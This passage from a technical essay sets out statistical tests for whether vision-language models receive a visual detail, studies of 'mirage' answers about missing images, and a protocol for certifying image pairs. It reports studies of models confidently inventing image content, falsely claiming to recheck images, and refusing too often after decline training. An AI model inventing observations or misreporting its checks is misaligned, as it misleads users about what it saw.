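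both wrong = 1 − R − F + P

This gives 8.61% for InternVL and 3.27% for Qwen3. InternVL reversed the two answers about as often as it got both right, so there is no sign that it could tell the originals from the edited copies. Qwen3 got both right more than twice as often as it reversed them, although its pair accuracy was lower.

### Counting the pairs with two wrong answers

The same calculation works when a paper gives only individual and pair accuracy. Take N pairs, with R now the number of pairs where both answers are right and W the number where both are wrong. Every other pair has one right answer, so the total number of right answers is

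2R + (N − R − W) = N + R − W

and therefore

W = N + R − (number of right answers)

On the on/under photographs in set A of What'sUp, CLIP had an individual accuracy of 61.7% and a pair accuracy of 23.3%. It got 127 of the 206 answers right, and both answers right in 24 of the 103 pairs. The number of pairs in which it gave the two answers the wrong way round is therefore W = 103 + 24 − 127 = 0.

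The sign test shows how surprising such a split is. It leaves out the pairs where both answers were the same. If the difference is missing, each remaining pair is equally likely to be both right or both wrong. The test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least this uneven in either direction. For 24 to 0, the probability is 2 × (½)²⁴, or about 1 in 8 million.

The table applies this to several results from Li and colleagues, including those for the version of LLaVA-1.5 that receives only the [CLS] token. They published the percentages, and the counts and probabilities are calculated here from those rounded figures.

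| Model and pairs | Individual accuracy | Pair accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, set A, left/right | 49.0% | 1.9% | 2 | 4 | 97 | 0.69 |
| CLIP, set A, on/under | 61.7% | 23.3% | 24 | 0 | 79 | < 0.0001 |
| CLIP, set B, left/right | 54.9% | 10.8% | 11 | 1 | 90 | 0.006 |
| CLIP, set B, front/behind | 51.5% | 7.8% | 8 | 5 | 89 | 0.58 |
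| LLaVA-1.5, [CLS] only, set A, left/right | 44.2% | 8.7% | 9 | 21 | 73 | 0.04 |
| LLaVA-1.5, [CLS] only, set A, on/under | 54.4% | 8.7% | 9 | 0 | 94 | 0.004 |
| CLIP, MMVP | 54.7% | 14.0% | 21 | 7 | 122 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-1.5, MMVP | 61.7% | 25.3% | 38 | 3 | 109 | < 0.0001 |

Rounding matters little here because one answer changes individual accuracy by a third to a half of a percentage point. The percentages fit 103 pairs in set A and 102 in set B, although the published numbers of photographs imply the reverse.

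Five of the eight rows lean clearly towards right answers, although all eight look like guessing or worse by the 25% standard. The two rows for the [CLS]-only model have the same pair accuracy, 8.7%, but in one the model was never wrong about both photographs, and in the other it was wrong about both more than twice as often as it was right about both. On MMVP's 150 pairs, coin tossing would on average give 37.5 pairs with two right answers and the same number with two wrong. LLaVA-1.5 almost exactly matched the first figure but got both answers wrong on only 3 pairs.

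One could instead test whether individual accuracy differs from 50%. The gap between R and W determines individual accuracy, so this test uses the same information, but the usual calculation treats every answer as a separate coin toss. For the [CLS]-only model on the on/under photographs, 206 coin tosses would land at least as far from 50% as the observed 54.4% about a quarter of the time, so the result seems unremarkable. The sign test gives a probability of 0.004. In the 94 pairs where the model gave the same answer twice, exactly one answer had to be right, so luck can't move the score on these pairs away from 50%. Treating them as 188 coin tosses therefore overestimates how much the accuracy could vary by chance.

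### Whether these questions suit the test

The sign test requires both images in a pair to have the same question and options but opposite right answers. MMVP is built this way, according to lmms-lab-eval's *MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns) Benchmark*, a corrected copy of the dataset. In What'sUp, the two photographs in a pair share two captions. Li and colleagues kept the options in the same order for both photographs when they questioned LLaVA-1.5.

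The answer key also has to be right. The original MMVP swapped the answers for two pairs, one about the length of an elephant's tusks and the other about whether an elderly person is standing or sitting. A model that saw these details perfectly would seem to get both pairs backwards. Li and colleagues corrected the labels. If they hadn't, and LLaVA-1.5 had been right about both pairs, its 38 to 3 would have become 36 to 5. Coin tosses would still give a result that lopsided less than once in a million attempts.

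Replies outside the two options can be much more misleading. Ma and colleagues counted them as wrong, and they made up 55% of a hosted Llama model's replies when it saw the real images without any hint. Its published accuracies imply that it was right about both images in 3 pairs and "wrong" about both in 102. Most of the errors were badly formatted replies, but anyone who ran a sign test on those figures would conclude that the model saw the images and reliably reported the opposite.

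The pairs must also be independent. Ma and colleagues asked about each of their 48 image pairs in four ways, using two wordings and two assignments of the answer letters. This produced 192 pairs of answers but not 192 independent tests, since a model that happens to get one wording right will probably get the other right too. So they kept all the answers about a pair together when they estimated uncertainty. The recalculated rows above have only one result per pair, but the pairs in set A have a lot in common because Kamath and colleagues photographed different objects around the same few pieces of furniture.

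If the two images in each pair are identical to the model, the shared furniture makes no difference, because only random variation can make its answers differ. If the vectors differ slightly, an irrelevant difference could recur across pairs. For instance, the photographer might have nudged the tripod each time she put an object under the table. CLIP could then get many on/under pairs right without registering where the object was. The 24 to 0 result would still show that the embeddings differ in a way that correlates with the right answer, but it would be weaker evidence that CLIP registers position.

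Finally, nobody should choose the pairs by looking at the answers of the model under test. That rules out using LazyBench to test GPT-4V, but not using MMVP to test LLaVA-1.5.

### The same answer for both images

This was by far the most common result in the table. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a benchmark of image pairs that differ in one important detail, calls this "collapse" and counts it separately from pairs with two wrong answers.

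One of the two answers is right, but it is little evidence that the model saw where the mug was. With repeatable decoding, the model would have given the same answer if the mug had been on the other side, so the mug's position didn't determine the answer. The answer came from something common to both cases, such as the wording of the question, the objects or a general tendency to answer "left".

It doesn't follow that the position was missing from the vectors. Ma and colleagues added a misleading hint to some of their questions. If the question was whether the cup is left of the bowl, the hint listed the bowl as the subject and the cup as the reference object. The text was the same for both images in a pair, and the prompt told the model that hints might be inaccurate. The counts for Qwen3-VL-8B, recalculated from the published accuracies over 192 pairs of answers, were:

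| Qwen3-VL-8B | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 129 | 8 | 55 |
| Misleading hint | 90 | 6 | 96 |

The images were the same in both rows, so the model received the same visual information. With the hint, the model gave the same answer to both images in dozens of pairs that it answered correctly without it, but the number of reversals did not increase. That makes sense, because text that is identical for both images can push both answers in one direction but doesn't help the model tell the images apart.

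Li and colleagues' relaxed scoring of MMVP detects shifts in probability that don't show in the model's answers. In effect, it also forces the model to match the two images with different answers, which raises the score expected from guessing. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) calculates that, with two images and four captions, random scores match both images correctly 1 time in 16 if each image's caption is chosen independently, and 1 time in 12 if the captions have to differ. With two captions, the same reasoning gives 1 in 4 and 1 in 2.

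The relaxed scores allow a sign test on all 150 MMVP pairs, including those where a model gave the same answer twice. LLaVA-1.5's probabilities moved the right way in 110 pairs and the wrong way in 40. CLIP's similarity scores moved the right way in 96 and the wrong way in 54. For CLIP, the p-value drops from about 0.01 with answers alone to under 0.001, which is stronger evidence that its pooled embeddings contain something useful about these pairs.

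### Different answers, right and reversed equally often

This is what sampling produces when the two images are identical to the model. InternVL's 8.86% and 8.61% on *WorldFact-Bench* fit this pattern.

They also fit a model that receives different vectors but can't use the difference to answer the question. Two photographs of a mug might differ in brightness, and if the model scores "left" and "right" almost equally, that could change its answer from "left" to "right" in some pairs and from "right" to "left" in others. Repeatable decoding separates these explanations, because even one reversed pair then shows that the model received two different inputs. CLIP's scores involve no sampling, so the 6 left/right pairs on which its answers differ show that the embeddings within those pairs aren't identical. The 2 to 4 split is no evidence that CLIP can use the difference to choose the right caption.

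Small counts can easily hide a real effect. CLIP gave different answers on only 13 of the front/behind pairs and got 8 of them right. If a model were right in three quarters of such cases in the long run, a sign test on 13 pairs would be significant at the 5% level only about a third of the time.

### Different answers, mostly right

A single pair with two right answers is weak evidence, because a model that gave different answers by chance would get them the right way round half the time. With five right pairs and no reversed ones, the p-value under the two-sided test is still 6%. With none reversed, it falls to 3% for six right pairs and 0.2% for ten.

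*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, shows how often a strong model can be right by luck. The researchers removed the images and videos from all 522 tasks and ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on them three times. It passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. One task asked whether a person in a rowboat had passed in front of another boat or behind it. The model correctly answered "behind" on the first attempt, then changed its answer on the next two. Someone who saw only the first attempt might have concluded that the model had seen the boats.

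If a model's answers over many pairs are the right way round far more often than reversed, and only the images differed, then the difference can't be missing from every pair. On MMVP, LLaVA-1.5 got 38 pairs the right way round and reversed 3, so the difference isn't missing from all of that collection, however similar the pooled embeddings are. It could still be missing from many of the 109 pairs where LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer twice. To test one particular pair, a researcher would have to sample many answers for each image and compare how often the model answers "left".

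Mostly right answers also don't show which visual difference the model used. The two photographs in an MMVP pair show different scenes, so a butterfly with closed wings may also be on a different plant or in different light, and a model could have learned to associate such scenes with closed wings. In *WorldFact-Bench*, the fakes are edited copies, so Qwen3 may have responded to traces of the editing rather than to the wrong fact. What'sUp has less of this problem because little changes between its photographs except the position of one object.

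### Different answers that follow another cue

A model can give different answers to a pair, even the right ones, for reasons unrelated to what the images show. In MMVP, one such reason could be the order of the images. The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face lists the first 100 questions with their answers. In 49 of these 50 pairs, option (a) is right for the first image and option (b) for the second. The exception is the pair about the elephant's tusks, and the corrected version swaps its answers.

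Suppose a researcher asks these questions in order within one conversation. A model that answers (a) the first time and switches to (b) when the same question is repeated will get 49 of 50 pairs right without using the images. A sign test would correctly reject chance, because the answers aren't random, but it wouldn't show that they depend on the images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* avoided this problem by asking each question in a new conversation.

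When both images have to appear in one conversation, asking about every pair in both orders shows whether the answers follow the order or the images. A model that follows the order will get nearly every pair right in one order and nearly every pair reversed in the other, while a model that uses the images will be right in both. The two orders are worth counting separately because pooled results can look like random guessing even when the answers within each order are almost perfectly regular. File names and other labels can be tested the same way, by swapping the labels, keeping the images as they are, and checking which of the two the answers follow.

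### Mostly reversed answers

A model that is wrong about both images far more often than it is right about both must also have received information that distinguishes them. Psychologists use this principle to catch people who fake a disability. *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who seemed to have an intellectual disability. An examiner asked him more than ten times which of two small sets of coins was worth more, and he chose the wrong set every time. Someone who couldn't tell would be wrong ten times in a row only about 0.1% of the time, so he must have known which set was worth more.

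Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) point out in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who fake a deficit answer at random on purpose, so their scores look just like those of people who have one. Similarly, a model that has the information but doesn't use it can produce an even split.

A score far below chance is a sign of deliberate avoidance in people, but it usually has a more mundane explanation in a model. *WorldFact-Bench* includes AIDE, a specialised detector of AI-generated images. By the same arithmetic as before, AIDE was right about both images in 2.6% of pairs and wrong about both in 13.2%, so it called originals fake about five times as often as edited copies. Perhaps the editing removed some trace that AIDE uses to detect fakes.

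A model and the benchmark may use "left" and "right" differently. Kamath and colleagues note that web captions sometimes define "left" from the viewer's position and sometimes from the pictured object's, while What'sUp always uses the viewer's. If an armchair faces the camera, a mug on the viewer's left is on the armchair's right. A model that used the armchair's left and right would get every such pair backwards, even with full access to the mug's position.

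The [CLS]-only version of LLaVA-1.5 got 9 left/right pairs right and 21 reversed, which may well be luck. With eight sign tests in the table, chance alone could produce at least one result this uneven up to about 30% of the time. A different understanding of "left" seems unlikely to be the cause, because the ordinary LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same kind of language model, got 101 of the same 103 pairs right and none reversed.

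## What confidence shows when the visual evidence is missing

A model's answer often includes more than "left" or "right". It may add that the model is 90% sure, or that the mug is clearly visible beside the plate. A model can produce either statement without having received the mug's position, although a reader will naturally assume that it did receive it.

A model's confident answer about where a mug is may be a reading of the image, meaning that the mug's position reached the model and determined the answer. It may be an inference from the rest of the scene. If the table is laid for a left-handed person, for example, the mug is probably on the left, even if the embedding vectors don't record where it is. Or the answer may be a claim to have seen something the model never received, as when the upload failed and there is no image. An inference also becomes a false claim if the model presents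 it as something it can see.

### Calibration on a pair

A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its confidence implies, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. "Confidence" can mean the probability the network assigns to its answer or a number it writes in its response. Both depend only on the model's inputs, so neither can differ systematically between two photographs with the same embedding.

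Take photograph x, with the mug on the left, and y, with the mug on the right, and ask about each equally often. Let r be a complete report, such as "left, 90% sure". Since r is equally likely for both photographs,

P(r is right) = p(r | x) / [p(r | x) + p(r | y)] = ½

A model that gives the same answer with confidence c for both images is right about only one of them, so it is overconfident by c − 0.5 on the pair. At 90% confidence, that is 40 percentage points. The formula also applies to each answer separately when the model's answers vary. If it sometimes answers "left, 90% sure" and sometimes "right, 70% sure", each answer is right half the time, so the only well-calibrated confidence on such pairs is 50%.

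One can object that the researcher has rigged the test. Suppose 90% of the ordinary photographs that produce vectors like these show the mug on the left. The model should then be 90% confident that the mug is on the left. By picking one photograph of each kind, the researcher changed the share to 50%, and the model could not detect the change from its input. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows only that it is July, and gives a 90% chance of a dry day, may be perfectly calibrated over many Julys. But if she is tested on ten dry days and ten wet ones, she will be right half the time.

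This objection is right that such pairs don't show the model to be badly calibrated in general. If one question in a hundred comes from such a pair and the model is right 90% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 0.01 × 50% + 0.99 × 90% = 89.6%, a difference hardly anyone would notice. But on this account, the model's confidence comes from what is common in photographs of this sort and would have been the same with the mug on the other side. That confidence can justify saying "probably on the left" but not "I can see it on the left".

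The excuse also depends on whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary photographs, which has to be checked. If the model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence about those photographs, it is overconfident there too. The excuse is plausible for questions with a usual answer, such as whether a motorcycle racer's suit has long sleeves. It is much weaker for which side of a plate a mug is on, because people put mugs on either side.

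### Inference from the rest of the scene

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) measured how confidently models can answer questions about an object from its surroundings alone. They used POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a photograph contains a certain object, such as a baseball glove. They took photographs that contained the object, removed it in three ways, and asked seven open models the same question again.

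When the object was blacked out along its exact outline, the models still answered "yes" 67 to 94% of the time. This leaves a glove-shaped hole, so some of those answers may be based on the outline. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object removes the outline too, and the models then answered "yes" 44 to 84% of the time. In another test, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, which made "no" the right answer. The six models tested this way still answered "yes" 27 to 63% of the time, and LLaVA-1.5-7B had the highest rate. Some of the photographs may have contained a second glove that the editing missed, but that is unlikely to explain rates this high.

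Without any image, the models' accuracy on POPE was between 50 and 57%, about what guessing gives, so they weren't simply in the habit of saying "yes". They needed an image, but one of a baseball field was often enough.

Lan and colleagues also measured the models' confidence with the margin log p(yes) − log p(no). A margin of 3 corresponds to a 95% probability of "yes" and a margin of 1 to 73%, so the model answers "yes" in both cases. The margins shrank when the object disappeared, often without changing the answer. They were still well above the margins for a missing image, where the models had little preference either way. So a model's probabilities can reflect a loss of evidence even when its one-word answer doesn't. The probabilities can't differ in this way between two images with the same embedding, because the model receives the same visual input for both.

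The models hardly ever expressed doubt when the image was missing, even when they could. When the researchers removed the image and added "unknown" as a third option, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time. When the picture was three-quarters random noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma-3-12B 78%, though neither had chosen it without a picture. The other five chose it 0 to 16% of the time. Some models seem to abstain when an image is visibly damaged but not when it is missing. On intact photographs, no model chose "unknown" more than 3% of the time, and two identically embedded photographs of a mug also look undamaged.

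### Descriptions of images that were never sent

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) use the term "mirage" for cases where a model describes visual content it never received without expressing any doubt. They distinguish this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it did receive.

To measure how common mirages are, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. Each question refers to a picture, but they sent the models only the text. GPT-5 judged the responses and counted a response as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence,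 most models produced mirages 90 to 100% of the time.

The details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number in one answer and a crowd count of ninety-eight in another. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each listed the anatomical features that supposedly identified it.

The scoring may exaggerate the rates somewhat, because it counts any response as a mirage unless the response admits the image is missing or expresses doubt. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels. The human labels matched only 48% of its mirage verdicts. Their test set also included answers about wrong images, which annotators found much harder to label than answers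 about blank ones, so the error on Phantom-0 is probably smaller.

In a second experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a medical image, again without sending one. They ran the prompt 200 times for each of five kinds of image, including chest X-rays, heart tracings and skin moles. "Normal" was among the most frequent diagnoses, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall. Melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up often. The prompt included a statement that there was one image attachment, which imitates how software labels real uploads but also gives the model false evidence that an image is present. The result is therefore better evidence of what can happen after a failed upload than of how often a model invents an image unprompted.

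One confident diagnosis of melanoma looks like a finding, but when 200 repeated runs produce many different diagnoses, it is clear that no image determined the answer. Agreement between runs would be much weaker evidence that an image did determine it. A model with a strong bias toward "left" could output that answer 200 times in a row for photographs that give it no information about where the mug is.

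### Right answers without an image

Mirages can also be correct. On six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average when the researchers withheld the visual input. That share includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If every question has five options, random guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both figures lowers the share to 57%.

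The remaining accuracy comes from general knowledge, hints in the wording and probably some memory of published test questions. To show how far such clues can go, Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays. On questions not used in training, it outscored the leading vision-language models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing what the X-rays supposedly showed, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

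GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with this instruction in 23 subject categories, higher in 5 and the same in 2. The researchers suggest that a model without an image has two modes, a cautious one for when it is told to guess and another in which it uses hidden patterns in the questions while describing an imaginary picture. The evidence for this is thin because, as they acknowledge, they didn't examine the model's internal states. The added instruction also asked for a reason for the answer, so telling the model about the missing image wasn't the only difference between the prompts.

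None of these clues would help on an identically embedded pair, where both images come with the same question but have opposite right answers.

### Mirages with the image present

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looks for mirage-like behaviour in models that did receive the image, and proposes two causes. One is "textual biases", where the model ignores the image and answers from the wording of the question. The other is "spurious images", where the question leads the model to internally represent visual content that isn't there, and the model answers from that.

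They gave two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, the same questions with and without the image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the response with the image as mirage-like. If the response without the image was that the model couldn't answer, they labelled the response with the image as genuine. For some questions, a slight rewording changed the label, which gave them examples with the same image and nearly the same text but different labels. They then trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal vectors.

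Linear probes on the vectors passed between layers were right 57 to 75% of the time on the separate benchmarks, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses was right 45 to 67% of the time, so in some cases the internal vectors added little. Probes on the difference between the runs with and without the image did far better, reaching 97% on a set of radiology questions. But the labels came from comparing those same two runs, which gave these probes a considerable advantage.

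The labels only approximate what the researchers wanted to measure. A model might read an X-ray correctly and also guess the right answer without it, in similar words, and its reading would then count as a mirage. Ben-Levi and colleagues call their results correlational and the two causes a hypothesis. Their main argument for spurious images is that the probes worked best on the radiology benchmark, where 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses seemed impossible to answer from the text, compared with 50 to 58% on the other two benchmarks.

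They found no sign of mirages in the vision encoder. This result was guaranteed for the reworded questions, because both versions came with the same image and the encoder doesn't receive the question. If spurious images exist, they arise in the language model. They could then also occur with an identically embedded pair, where the model could fill in a position for the mug that its visual input doesn't contain.

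### From a missing image to a missing detail

In Futurism's *AI Fata Morgana*, Asadi asks how far we can trust a model that reports signs of melanoma in an image when it can report the same signs without an image. Identically embedded pairs fall between these two cases. The model has information from a real picture, including the mug, the plate and the light on the table, and lacks only the details that distinguish the two photographs.

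The mirage studies show that a model can produce fluent visual detail in a confident tone without any visual input, so neither the fluency nor the confidence is good evidence that a particular detail reached the model. The rates in those studies can't be assumed to hold for same-embedding pairs, where they could be higher or lower. A model that receives most of the scene has more to infer from and fewer signs that anything is missing. But it also has less to invent, and it might describe the table accurately without claiming to know where the mug is.

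Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* describes two measurements for medical models: how often the answer changes when the image is swapped for another, and how often the model's reasoning contains specific, confident visual descriptions with no basis in the image. Both could be applied to pairs of different images with the same embedding. For such a pair, any change in the answer can only reflect random variation, so the second measurement would be the informative one.

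No published experiment seems to measure a model's confidence, its use of an "I can't tell" option or the visual details it invents when shown image pairs known to give it identical input. *Eyes Wide Shut?* reported that models invented explanations for wrong answers on MMVP, but for many of MMVP's image pairs the relevant detail reached the model.

### Claims to have checked the image again

Models that reason at length before answering often write that they will look at the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do. They made 800 pairs of diagrams, charts and other images that look alike but have different answers to the same question. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the image with its partner and let the model continue.

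Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, the largest reasoning model in the study, normally answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. After the image was swapped, it answered only 34.1% correctly, mostly because it continued as if the first image were still there. The version of the same model without long reasoning dropped much less, from 81.1% to 61.3%. Each model's accuracy on the two sets of images, shown alone, differed by at most 6.3 points, so the swapped images were not too hard. The images in each pair had an average CLIP similarity of 0.95, but models could still answer correctly about either one.

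When the request to look again came from the user, in a new message, the large model's accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The user's request also raised the model's attention to the image (the weight its layers give to the visual tokens) about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. In a smaller reasoning model, artificially doubling those weights raised post-swap accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%, still well below its normal 76.0%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models can read the new image but fail to direct their attention to it.

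The situation is artificial, because images don't normally change mid-answer, and a model that relies on its earlier description saves effort and will seldom be wrong. But the low accuracy doesn't depend on the inserted sentence, since accuracy was as low or lower when the image was swapped at a point where the model had written such a sentence itself. And a statement that the model is checking the picture is misleading if the model then relies on its earlier description.

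If the researchers made the same swap with two images that share an embedding, the model's visual input wouldn't change, so asking it to look again couldn't produce a recovery like the one from 34.1% to 85.4%.

### Whether a confident error is deceptive

In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treats answers about missing images as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, and classified 87% of responses from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% from GPT-5's reasoning version. During GPT-5's training, it had deleted images from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

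The 9% seems hard to reconcile with GPT-5's high mirage rate on Phantom-0. The questions and scoring differ, and the 2026 study found that ordinary prompt changes can move the rates a great deal, so neither number is a fixed property of the model.

By this definition, a response is deceptive only if it misrepresents what went on inside the model, so a false statement isn't enough. If a model says "left" about both photographs, x and y, in an identically embedded pair, and decoding is fully repeatable, its internal computation is the same in both cases. The true answer about x and the false answer about y are therefore either both honest or both deceptive, so the error can't be the evidence of deceit.

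Such evidence would have to come from a mismatch between the report and the process that produced it. For example, a model might write in its reasoning that no image arrived, then tell the user what the image shows. Or it might assign nearly equal probabilities to "left" and "right" but write that it is certain. The second case is still ambiguous, because the model may be poor at putting its probabilities into words.

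Confident errors are also weak evidence that visual information is missing. In the swap experiment, the reasoning models were wrong about images they could read well when asked properly.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way vision-language models normally learn. The training data contain a question, an image that fits it and an answer. Let Q, V and A stand for these three. The best model that ignores images has a higher loss than the best model that uses them, and the gap is exactly

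I(A; V | Q)

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the question nearly gives the answer away, there is little pressure to use the image. And because every training image fits its question, the loss never depends on what the model does without a suitable image.

Their remedy is to train the connector to match questions with the right images, and then to train the language model on each question four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model is trained to refuse in the last three cases. They did 15 training runs on ten models, training some models from several random starting points. On the unsuitable images in a held-out test, the mirage rate was between 0.450 and 0.882 before training and between 0.029 and 0.181 after. Their judge, which also used a description of the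 image, agreed with people better than the text-only judge did but still overcounted mirages.

The improvement depended on the type of image. This table gives the averages over four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Image shown with the question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Mirage rate | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, of another kind | Mirage rate | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong, of the same kind | Mirage rate | 0.375 | 0.244 |
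| Right | False refusals | 0.026 | 0.148 |

The training also made the model refuse to answer questions about suitable images. Over the four runs, the rate of these false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most. In one run of another model, InternVL3-8B, the model refused 44.3% of the time when it had the right image, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. Practice in refusing wasn't enough by itself, because the mirage rate stayed at 77.3% when the researchers trained with unanswerable questions about suitable images instead of wrong images.

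Of the wrong images in this test, those of the same kind as the original, such as another patient's chest X-ray, are the closest to pairs with identical embeddings, and the model improved least on them. Identically embedded pairs are harder still, because both photographs show a mug and a plate and the question fits both. Since x and y have the same embedding, the model must refuse equally often for each, and this benchmark would count all of those refusals as false. To refuse when it should, a model would have to learn which details its encoder fails to preserve, which is a different skill from noticing that an image is unsuitable.

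Training on the pairs themselves could teach it to be less confident. If x and y appear equally often with their correct answers, and the model gives "left" the probability p for both, its average loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = ½. In a mixture with ordinary photographs that produce nearly the same vectors, the best p would move back towards whichever answer is more common among them. The model would then be calibrated for that mixture and, unless the mixture happened to be balanced, overconfident on the pairs again.

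## How to certify a pair and run the control

There seems to be no known pair of ordinary photographs with identical patch tokens, so a researcher who wants this control has to build a pair and prove that it works. A pair is certified once the researcher has shown that its two images are identical, or differ by less than a stated harmless amount, at the bottleneck of the system under test. Suppose the system is LLaVA-1.5-7B, running on the researcher's own computer, and the claim is "the mug is left of the plate".

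### Building the pair

The images x and y have to differ in something that the system removes. Ordinary photographs of a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to the right of it won't work, because LLaVA-1.5 tells such photographs apart almost every time. One option is to photograph a plate between two plain cups, as a square image of 672 by 672 pixels, and draw a handle on the left cup in x and on the right cup in y. The handles would consist of the striped patterns that Cakiroglu and colleagues used, which cancel exactly when the software halves the image. At full size, people see a mug to the left of the plate in x and to the right of it in y, but LLaVA receives the same picture of two cups without handles both times.

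Nobody seems to have built this pair, but the ten exact pairs that Cakiroglu and colleagues made for LLaVA-1.5-7B rely on the same cancellation. When the stripes are strong enough for people to see easily, they are up to 60 brightness steps lighter or darker than their surroundings, so the cups and the table need medium tones. The files also need a lossless format, because JPEG compression would disturb the stripes. Kamath and colleagues note that JPEG compression alone significantly changes CLIP's representation of an image.

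The handle in this pair disappears before the image reaches CLIP's encoder. The pair can show what LLaVA reports about a detail it never received, but not which details the encoder loses.

### Comparing everything the model receives

Where the image enters the language model depends on the model's design. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needed a different intervention method for each type of model. LLaVA and InternVL3 pass the encoder's output through a small network, while Llama-3.2-Vision has dedicated layers in which text tokens attend to the image. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token and feeds visual tokens from several encoder layers into several layers of the language model.

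A researcher who compared only the tokens at Qwen3-VL's input could easily certify a bad pair, because the model also receives image information at later entry points. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) studied models with this design. They recoloured one object in a photograph, such as turning a red bus blue, then sent the original to some entry points and the recoloured version to others and asked about the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later entry points received the recoloured version, and 5% changed when only the main one did. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, 65 to 74% of the answers changed when only the main entry point received it, and none changed when only the later ones did.

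Du and colleagues gave the later entries of Qwen3-VL's 32B model stripes running in a conflicting direction. This changed 20% of the answers when the main entry had a sharp image, and 81% when they blurred that image slightly. The later entries had more influence when the main entry offered weaker evidence. If two images match at the main entry, it offers no evidence about how they differ, so the later entries could well decide the answer.

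The comparison therefore has to cover every number at every entry. If z(x) and z(y) are the complete lists, the test for exact equality is

maxᵢ |zᵢ(x) − zᵢ(y)| = 0

The number of visual tokens, their position codes and any record of the image's original size also have to match. The scaled pixels are the best place to start, because if they are identical, the encoder's outputs are too, apart from rounding differences between batches. A high similarity score from a separate copy of CLIP can't replace this comparison.

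The researcher also has to make sure the difference can't reach the model in other ways, such as through file names, high-resolution tiles or zoom tools.

### Running the trials

With the tensors (the arrays of numbers) compared and the other routes closed, the test itself could go as follows:

1. **Check that people see the difference.** Show them the full-size images and ask on which side of the plate the mug with the handle is. A screen that shrinks the picture by half may hide the handle from people as well. For What'sUp, Kamath and colleagues had experts judge whether the right caption was an obvious choice or left room for ambiguity, and on a sample of 100 images the experts' accuracy was 100%.
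2. **Add positive controls.** Draw the same handles in plain dark lines, which survive the scaling. If LLaVA can't say which side these handles are on, its errors on the certified pair may be due to the wording or to the odd-looking cups.
3. **Fix the prompt.** Use the same question for all images, ask it in a new conversation each time, and offer "I can't tell" as an answer. Put "left" before "right" in half of the trials.
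4. **Randomise the order.** Let a random number decide which image goes first, and send all of them in batches of the same size.
5. **Send x twice.** Any variation between two runs of the same file shows how much variation to expect without a visual difference.
6. **Write down in advance what would refute absence.** If two runs of x agree exactly, a single difference between the answer probabilities for x and y is enough. If the answers involve sampling, use the sign test on many pairs, with its threshold fixed beforehand.

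The last step matters because a researcher who finds that LLaVA gets some certified pairs right might discard those pairs as badly made and keep the rest, which would guarantee the expected result. In *Seen but Unsaid*, a study of how models compare two images, Zhang (2026) fixed the decision criteria before each analysis and listed those that the results did not meet.

### Ranking the evidence for absence

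Exact equality isn't always attainable, and researchers often have to argue from weaker evidence that a model lacks a detail. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. The two images are exactly equal at the bottleneck.
2. They differ slightly, and a justified sensitivity bound shows that the difference can't change the answer.
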